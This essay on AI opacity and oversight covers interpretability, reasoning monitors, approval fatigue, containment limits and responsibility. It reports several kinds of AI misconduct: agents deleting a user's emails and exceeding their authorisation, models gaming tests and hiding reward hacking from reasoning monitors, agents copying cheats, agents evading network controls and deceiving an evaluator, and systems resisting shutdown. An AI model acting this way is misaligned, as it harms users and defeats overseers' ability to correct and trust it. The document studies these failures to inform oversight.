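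OpenClaw has a safeguard that saves important information before compaction, but it evidently did not help. Where a user puts an instruction may matter more. The software inserts the operating instructions on every turn, but an instruction given in the conversation lasts only if each summary keeps it. Even if an instruction is kept, the model may fail to follow it. Code that blocked deletions until Yue confirmed them would have worked regardless of what the summary left out.

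The failure to stop was a separate fault. According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the task, but Yue had sent longer messages. If the reply is correct, the software treated that exact word as a command and passed everything else to the model as ordinary text. A user in a hurry could hardly be expected to know this.

### Acting beyond the user's authority

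An agent can exceed its authority without doing obvious damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a story much like Yue's, in which an agent that should only have made suggestions deletes some emails that turn out to be worthless promotions. A test that measures only harm would score this as safe. The researchers set out to measure how often agents exceed their authority in this way.

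They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority, and built 286 tasks from them by varying the setting, the possible harm and the source of pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the right fix, but it also posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

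In the test environment, the agent can take the forbidden action but can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal to overstep. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

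| Runs compared | Share that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Direct harm / no direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions / ordinary pressures | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. More reasoning did not help overall, perhaps because a model can reason at length about how to do a task without considering whether a particular step is allowed. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action.

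Ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tedious procedure, led agents to exceed their authorisation more often than text planted by an attacker did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what a user has authorised.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, but asking may not have been the reason. They may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also never tires of questions or approves a forbidden action by mistake, as a real person might. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes that consulting the user reduces overstepping.

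The study's tasks come from known failures, and each one includes some pressure to overstep, so agents could overstep much less often in everyday use. The paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorised therefore does not follow for ordinary tasks. The study may also have missed some oversteps, because it counted only the actions listed in advance for each task. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the study could not detect a goal that drifts over days.

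The 19.2% therefore mixes several kinds of failure. The tasks include ambiguous phrases that an agent can misread, large collections of material in which it can lose track of an early detail about the limits, and old instructions that no longer apply but still seem to. In some tasks, the permitted method takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. An agent that takes the shortcut may have the same goal as before, remember its instructions and understand them, but give too little weight to the user's limits.

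In a few runs, it was unclear whether the agent had overstepped. A human reviewer checked 100 runs and disagreed with the AI judge in three about whether the agent's actions were authorised. In one, the user had asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. It also sent the venue, city, ticket type and a short memo. The reviewer considered the extra details unauthorised, while the AI judge treated them as context.

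## Why designers and users cannot see how the system decides

Opacity is a person's inability to find out how a system reaches its outputs or what it will do next. Suppose the delivery robot turns back at an open corridor, and three people want to know why. The nurse sees only that the sample has come back. The hospital's technical manager can read the log, which records the time, the camera image and the steering command. The engineer who trained the steering network can also read every number in the network, but she may still be unable to explain why the robot turned back. All three face opacity, but each would need different help to overcome it.

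### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps its code, data or instructions to itself. The second is lack of technical training, since most people can't read code even when a company publishes it. The third is how machine learning works at scale. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters together, and the result may not break down into steps that match the concepts people reason with.

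A court could order the robot's manufacturer to publish its software. That would end the secrecy, but the nurse would need an expert to read the code. If the robot is scripted, the expert will find the rule for obstacles that answers her question. If a trained network steers the robot, the expert will be no more able than the engineer to see how it decides.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies Burrell's third source as a variant of an older idea, epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people.

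On this definition, the same robot can be opaque to the nurse but not to the engineer, and an explanation can make it less opaque to the nurse. Not all writers on AI use the word this way. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity may refer either to a property of the system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. The second usage is more helpful for fixing the problem because it specifies who lacks what knowledge.

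Whether a system is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". If every multiplication is relevant, a pocket calculator is opaque to everybody. Humphreys lets relevance vary with the process and the person, just as one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. The nurse may need to know only whether the robot detected an obstacle, but to prevent a repeat, the engineer needs to know what in the image the network responded to.

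### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what skilled people with full access to a system can still fail to know. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

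Designers can know how a system searches without knowing its whole structure or the details of a particular run. The team behind NASA's Remote Agent knew how its planner searched, but the agent deadlocked because of something they did not know about its structure. The planner's first search also surprised them, because they did not know that the file of asteroid targets on board was different from the one they expected.

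Creel's examples come from science. Cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover that by reading the program. In climate models, programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motivation, until it is hard to say what algorithm the whole model follows. People wrote every line of those climate models, so programmers can fail to understand their own software even when it doesn't use machine learning.

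With a trained network, the engineer usually has the code and can replay a run exactly, but she lacks functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm the network follows. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides training and one that training produces. Engineers chose the first and can describe it in a few pages. A company that publishes only its training method has therefore told people little about the procedure that steers its robot. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the wider habit of assuming that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it.

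### What each person can find out

The table covers the case where the hospital rents an agent and one firm both trained its language model and built the software around it. Often different firms do these two jobs, and then the one that builds the agent may not have access to the model's parameters either.

| Question | Designer | Deploying company (the hospital) | User (the nurse) |
|---|---|---|---|
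| What are the model's parameters? | Can read all of them | Cannot see them, unless the designer publishes them | As for the hospital |
| What instructions and tools does the agent have? | Knows those it supplied | Knows those it added, and any the designer documents | Knows what the hospital passes on |
| What did the agent observe and do on this trip? | Knows if the hospital shares its logs | Can read the logs it keeps | Sees the result |
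| Why did it choose this step? | Has partial evidence from experiments, internal analysis and written reasoning | Has the written reasoning, if the designer supplies it | Has whatever explanation the agent gives |
| What will it do in a new situation? | Can extrapolate from tests | Can extrapolate from the designer's tests and local experience | Can extrapolate from past trips |

The hospital knows some things that the designer does not, such as which corridors close at night. Someone investigating a failure may need to combine what both know. The nurse depends on the designer and the hospital in nearly every row, and the designer has only partial answers to the last two questions.

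### Why reading every parameter is not enough

A very small network shows what the engineer is up against. Suppose it has three inputs, each 0 or 1, for whether the camera shows a barrier (b), a person (p) and a yellow sign (s). The robot stops if

2b + p + s ≥ 2

The robot's parameters are 2, 1, 1 and the threshold. Anyone can go through the eight combinations of inputs and find that the robot stops for a barrier, or for a person and a sign together. That rule describes its behaviour completely, but somebody had to work it out from the numbers. A camera image has far too many inputs to check every combination, and the units between the image and the steering command have no labels like "barrier".

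Even a complete description of the system does not explain why a sign should count as much as a person. A programmer could explain a rule she had written, but the numbers that set this weighting came from training.

Checking the arithmetic by hand would not show how the system decides. A language model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications for each token it writes, so a person who did one per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check a single token. Humphreys had earlier suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for someone to examine each step. Creel objects that nobody would live to finish checking a long enough program, and that a person who did finish would know every step was correct without understanding how the steps together produced the result.

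The engineer can cover the sign in the stored image, run the network again and see whether the command changes. If it does, the sign mattered in this case, though perhaps not by itself. In the small network above, for example, a sign stops the robot only if a person is there too. She can run this test only on images she already has, and the robot's next unexpected command will come from a new one.

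### The design-time knowledge gap

Mihály Héder named this last difficulty the "design-time knowledge gap" in 2020. He was criticising a popular kind of ethical puzzle, in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups of people and the public votes on which. These puzzles have few options and certain outcomes. A driver might face such a choice, but Héder argues that designers never do, because they have to settle the car's behaviour beforehand, without knowing which situations will arise or whether the car will perceive them correctly.

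He gives two reasons for the gap: designers cannot fully predict the environment, and they cannot fully predict the system either. Some of his examples of the second have nothing to do with neural networks. If one of two otherwise identical cars is bright yellow and the other pale grey, pedestrians may fail to notice the grey one, although the colour was never part of the design. Computer chips slow down when they get hot, so a car may recognise an object less well on a warm day. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that improves its route for as long as time allows could find a worse detour around the same barrier on a hot afternoon than on a cool morning, even with the same map.

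The gap between what designers know and what the system will do varies a great deal among the hospital robots. The scripted robot's designers can say what it will do at any barrier its sensors detect, so what they don't know is mostly what it will meet in the corridor. The designers of the learned steering policy don't know that either, and they also know too little about the policy to say how it will respond. Not every failure in use comes from this gap. Ariane 5's engineers, for example, knew the planned flight path before launch but didn't test the software against it.

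Héder probably overstates how much designers have to foresee. If a robot's motor cannot drive it faster than walking speed, the robot will stay slow even in places its designers did not foresee, as long as the motor works as specified. Design also continues after release, and a manufacturer that collects a year of logs will know about many situations it did not foresee at first, though each software update can create new ones. Héder also describes systems with no responsible person present at run time, which fits a driverless car better than an email agent whose user is monitoring it.

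As a remedy, he proposes that people work with a system and see whether they feel able to predict it. This would expose a robot that constantly confuses the porters, but it would not have protected Summer Yue, because weeks of trials on a small inbox had given her good reason to feel that she could predict her OpenClaw agent.

### Explaining a decision from the outside and the inside

The designers of a trained network lack a description of how it turns inputs into outputs, and interpretability research tries to recover one. Some methods use only the system's inputs and outputs. Creel describes one called LIME, which takes a single case, queries the system about it, and fits a simple linear formula to the answers. A doctor can then see which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. This may be useful, but the diagnostic system weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. The formula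 approximates the system's behaviour for cases close to that patient's and may be wrong about the next patient.

Other methods examine a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled individual prompts. They first trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. They then changed features in the original model to check the graph.

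For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible story, because they used their explanation to predict the effect of a change and the prediction was correct.

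The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper on the method by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that the best substitute they built to imitate a smaller model chose the same next token as that model in only about half of cases. The graphs the method produces also don't show how the model decides which earlier parts of the text to draw on. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

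An agent sorting an inbox reads thousands of words and makes dozens of decisions, each of which may depend on something much earlier in the text. The method is weakest at tracing that kind of dependence, so it could hardly have explained why Yue's agent began deleting emails. Its successes also include only the mechanisms the researchers managed to find, so an explanation may be correct and still omit mechanisms that would matter in another case.

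Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which left each unit with few connections. They could then isolate and understand small circuits that performed simple tasks. They had not found a way to keep models this easy to understand beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a commercial language model has.

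### Written reasoning as evidence

The hospital's manager could read the reasoning that a language-model agent writes before it acts. This text can influence the agent's actions because it becomes part of the model's input, and on a long task the model may have nowhere else to keep an intermediate result. For example, if the reasoning contains "the basement is flooded, so take the lift", that sentence can affect the route.

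In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. During training, one of their models sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without writing a working program. Another language model, assigned to look for the cheating, caught 95% of cases when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions.

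A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

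They also trained models in settings where a similar hint always led to a reward, even though it pointed to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings, their outputs mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

Differences in task difficulty can reconcile the two groups' results. A model can pick the hinted answer to a multiple-choice question without writing anything about the hint, but cheating on a long programming task takes some planning. Written reasoning is therefore probably most informative when the model could not have done the task without it. An easy decision, such as deleting an email, may not appear in the written reasoning at all.

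A model's stated reasoning can also describe a method that the model did not use. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

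### A penalty that changed the reasoning

Developers who object to something in a model's written reasoning may be tempted to penalise it in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

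The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

| What Google measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

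Anyone who monitored only the wording would have been misled into thinking the problem was shrinking. Suppose a batch of tasks contained 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that number grew by 26%, as the signs did. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801, or only 10%. In that case, most of the 61% fall would have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

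In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large one. But Baker and colleagues had found the same pattern the year before. When they penalised their model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing the intention. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

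Models also differ in how well they can control the content of their reasoning when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. This ability makes it less reassuring when a model's recorded reasoning shows no problems, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

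### Asking a model to judge an act

One could ask an agent beforehand whether a certain act would be acceptable, instead of reading its reasoning. This test is easy to run, but a disturbing case in 2026 showed that it can establish little.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. Researchers at the institute later simulated the situation to study Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind the most severe case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently went ahead even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Its judgement of an action therefore did not reliably predict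 whether it would take it. They found similar results in models from other companies.

The model's reasoning during the task was not much more helpful. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against excusing the behaviour in the recreated tests on the grounds that the people there really were simulated, because the model had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real.

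When a model is asked whether an action is harmful, the question directs its attention to harm. Halfway through a task, the same model has the same parameters but very different inputs, which direct its attention to the next step. A consideration that would decide its answer to the question may then have little or no effect on what it does.

### What users are not told

Secrecy also makes these systems opaque, and it is the only cause that a company could remove by publishing what it already knows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues released in early 2026, documents 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation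 of the agent itself.

The missing evaluations matter because a user cannot learn from a safety report on the language model whether the agent's software preserves her instructions when it shortens the conversation. The index counts only what developers disclose, so some of the 25 may have run careful tests and kept the results private, but this leaves users no better informed than if there had been no tests.

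Users may not realise they are dealing with an agent. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that people recognise agents by cues such as a body, self-initiated movement and coherent behaviour over time. A video recommendation system has almost none of these. It acts only when the user opens the page, but it learns her tastes and selects whatever keeps her watching. If she meant to go to bed at eleven, the system may be working against that goal while she treats it like a television guide.

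Crook's argument fits recommenders better than language-model agents, which write in the first person and may send a message unprompted. People are more likely to make the opposite mistake with these agents, thinking of them as colleagues and assuming they know what a colleague would know. Yue's increasingly urgent messages would have stopped a human assistant at once.

### People are opaque too

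If opacity were a sufficient reason to distrust a decision-maker, it would rule out people as well. Hospitals trust porters with blood samples even though nobody can read a porter's brain. Human explanations are not very reliable either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked for reasons, no one mentioned the position.

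So the comparison removes one argument against machines, that they can't fully and accurately explain how they decide. But a hospital relies on several things other than the porter's account of his neurons.

The nurse can predict much of what the porter will do by imagining herself in his place, because they have similar bodies, fears and upbringings. Nobody has to tell him that a detour through the isolation ward is a bad idea. A language model has learned from human writing, so it often gives the answer a person would give, but the UK experiments show how far its conduct can depart from those answers. People also do things they admit are wrong, but we have long experience of when they do, such as when they are tired, frightened or well paid. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month.

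Another basis for trust is a track record. An engineer can test a machine more thoroughly than a porter, by running the same frozen network through the same corridor a thousand times. But a porter who has been careful with blood samples for ten years will probably be careful with medicines, while an agent's record may not carry over even to a larger inbox, or to a new version of the software around the same model. A machine's errors can also be more widespread, because a network used in five hundred hospitals may misread the same sign in all of them, whereas one porter's mistake delays one delivery.

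People are also answerable for what they do. A supervisor can question the porter and compare his account with what others saw. The porter may lose his job, and if he keeps it, he will remember the conversation the next day. An agent can also give an account, and logs often make it easier to check than the porter's. But the agent has no job or licence to lose, and if its parameters are frozen, a reprimand stops affecting it once the text is no longer in its input.

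The people who build and deploy the agent can still answer for it without understanding every parameter. The manufacturer decided that the robot was fit for hospitals, and the hospital decided which doors it could open. Each can explain what it tested, what it knew about the gaps, and why it went ahead. If the robot drives through the isolation ward, saying that the network chose the route does not explain why anyone gave the robot access.

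## What opacity does to oversight

Oversight is people's ability to foresee, watch, correct and stop what a system does, and to answer for it. Opacity impairs foresight most, because nobody has the knowledge needed to predict a trained network's next command. It interferes much less with stopping the system, since a porter can cut the hospital robot's power without knowing why it moved.

### What a clean test record proves

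An engineer can read the scripted robot's rules and exclude some failures altogether. With a learned policy, she mostly has to run trials and count the failures. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without one. If each delivery fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3/n.

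At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million deliveries would produce about 1,000 failures. Five hundred hospitals, each making fifty deliveries a day, would reach a million in forty days. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs can't show that. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take three million clean runs, which would take one robot 57 years at ten minutes a run.

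The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the system stays the same. If the engineer replays one recorded trip 3,000 times through a frozen network that doesn't choose at random, she has done one test. Retraining the network after a failure produces a new one, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

The assumption that causes most trouble in an open environment is that the tests resemble use. Suppose a share w of real deliveries involves something the tests never included, such as wet resin on the floor. If the failure rate is p in familiar situations and q in the new ones, the overall rate is

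(1 − w)p + wq

With w at 1% and q at 20%, the overall rate is at least 0.2%, or 2,000 failures in a million, even if the robot never fails in a familiar situation. The 3,000 clean runs put no limit on q, and nobody knows w either. Simulation makes it easy to add runs, but they will include the resin only if the simulation's designers think of it.

### Agents that behave differently in company

Other agents are part of an agent's environment, so testing an agent alone may not resemble using it in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which correct code always failed one visible test because the test expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to give up and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it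 broke the rule against bypassing tests in order to pass the faulty one.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. The figures below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
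|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The model's parameters were the same in every row, so the differences in behavior came from the text the agents read. A developer who had tested only lone agents would have expected about one in fourteen to cheat.

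In the first round of team work, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which promised that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

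Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may work as permission, or the record may supply a method that passes. The label matters, because changing it while keeping the code the same changed the result. But agents also copied many rejected cheats, which fits the second explanation. If that is right, catching a cheat will only partly prevent copying as long as other agents can still see it.

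In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In the smaller teams, 20% of warned agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work, because every task contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments give developers a good reason to test agents in teams, with the kind of shared record they will have when deployed. Vaid also suggests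 that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Approving and watching

If tests can't show what an agent will do, a person can check its actions as it works, but this is difficult. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and she cited research showing that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens.

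Taking over is no easier, because an operator who rarely controls the plant by hand loses the skill and then needs it just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

She also noticed that an operator can't check every decision of a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than a person could. In 1983 those decisions usually followed written rules, which someone could study afterwards. A trained network has no such written rules to study.

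People may also trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. A nurse might see that a corridor is wet but still send the robot down it because the screen shows it as clear. She might also overlook a late sample because no alarm sounded.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

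Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only to just under 90%.

The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since the study supported its decision to make the automated check the default. Willison, who doesn't work for the company, finds it entirely believable that constant confirmations wear people out, but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. The check relies on a trained model too, so developers have to estimate its failure rate from imperfect tests.

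People look harder at some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or cost rather than danger, but they show that someone has read the plan. A nurse could review the delivery robot's plan in the same way, approving "go through the basement and wait at the laboratory" instead of every turn.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than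 by approving each action.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users stop the right turns, and nobody counted the harmful turns that users let pass. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. If that is roughly right, a person who reviewed only irreversible actions would see about eight requests per thousand actions, and might still be reading them carefully at the end of the day. The difficulty is sorting the actions correctly, because nobody would review an irreversible action that was misclassified as reversible.

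### Limits that need no insight into the agent

A locked door keeps the robot out of the isolation ward whether it was following a yellow sign, a bad map or a stranger's instructions. The hospital can set such limits without understanding how the robot makes decisions, as long as the robot can't change them.

The simplest limit is on permissions. An agent that only suggests replies to emails doesn't need the ability to send replies or delete emails. Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated area in which an agent can run code, as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Narrow permissions also block useful actions that nobody foresaw. For example, the robot can't deliver the sample before it expires if the only open route to the laboratory is through a door it isn't allowed to open.

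A budget limits how much of something the agent can use, such as time, money or the number of messages it may send. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to £50 each and £1,000 a day in total. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million refunds would lose at most £50,000. If the tests were unrepresentative and the real rate is far higher, the shop still can't lose more than £1,000 a day. The drawback is that a customer who asks for a legitimate refund after the day's money has run out can't get it from the agent that day.

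Designers can also make actions reversible. An email program can keep deleted messages for thirty days, and an agent can hold a payment until the next morning. Reversible deletion would have helped Summer Yue, whose agent deleted hundreds of emails before she could stop it. But delays are a nuisance, and keeping deleted messages is awkward when the user deleted them for privacy. Nobody can recall a message once the recipient has read it, and an undo function helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

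A stop command also has to work outside the model, unlike the messages Yue typed. A switch that cuts off the agent's computer or its access to accounts doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. This matters because, Rudaw reports, a panel of scientists advising the United Nations found in its preliminary report that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

Stopping can do harm too. A robot that halts in a narrow corridor blocks stretchers, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old location and some in the new one. Designers therefore have to work out a safe state for each task, such as parking in the nearest side room. They need to know something about the task to do this, but they don't need to understand the network.

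Other limits are rules that developers want the model itself to follow. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

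The principle of failing rather than breaking a rule suits open environments because it covers situations that nobody listed. The agent only has to recognise that it can't finish without breaking a rule. This leaves more work unfinished, sometimes unnecessarily, since a cautious model may give up where a sensible person would see that the rule was never meant to apply. The principle is also less reliable than a technical block, because it works only if training has made the model follow it. Vaid's instructions contained much the same principle. Claude Opus 5.5 followed it every time, while most of the gpt-5.6-luna agents ignored it once they had seen a cheat accepted.

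### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

External limits can also fail. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes an incident that took place between May and July of that year. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps.

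The press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. That suggests the remedy is better security. The panel is more worried that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and that safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them.

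This worry is an argument against relying on any single barrier, but barriers still help. An agent with no access to a payment system has to get around that obstacle before it can spend money, and each obstacle gives people another chance to notice. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen, and it adds that ending this incident doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

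### Who answers for the damage

When an opaque system does harm, it may be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some learning machines the answer is nobody. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
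2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use can't, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for some of what it does, and the machine can't take responsibility either.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to release a system they knew was unpredictable. If the manufacturer couldn't predict where the robot would go, it had a reason to restrict the robot or keep it out of hospitals.

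In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) apply this reply to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly. They also argue that talk of misaligned agents moves the blame from companies to models, and they object to reading the agents' written messages as evidence of human-like intentions.

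They are right that a company should not escape blame because its product surprised it, but a model can be misaligned and the company also negligent, if the model learned something its developers didn't want and the developers failed to contain it. The brief itself, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, attributes such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Investigators also need to know what the model learned, or the company may repair the network restrictions and train the next model in the same way.

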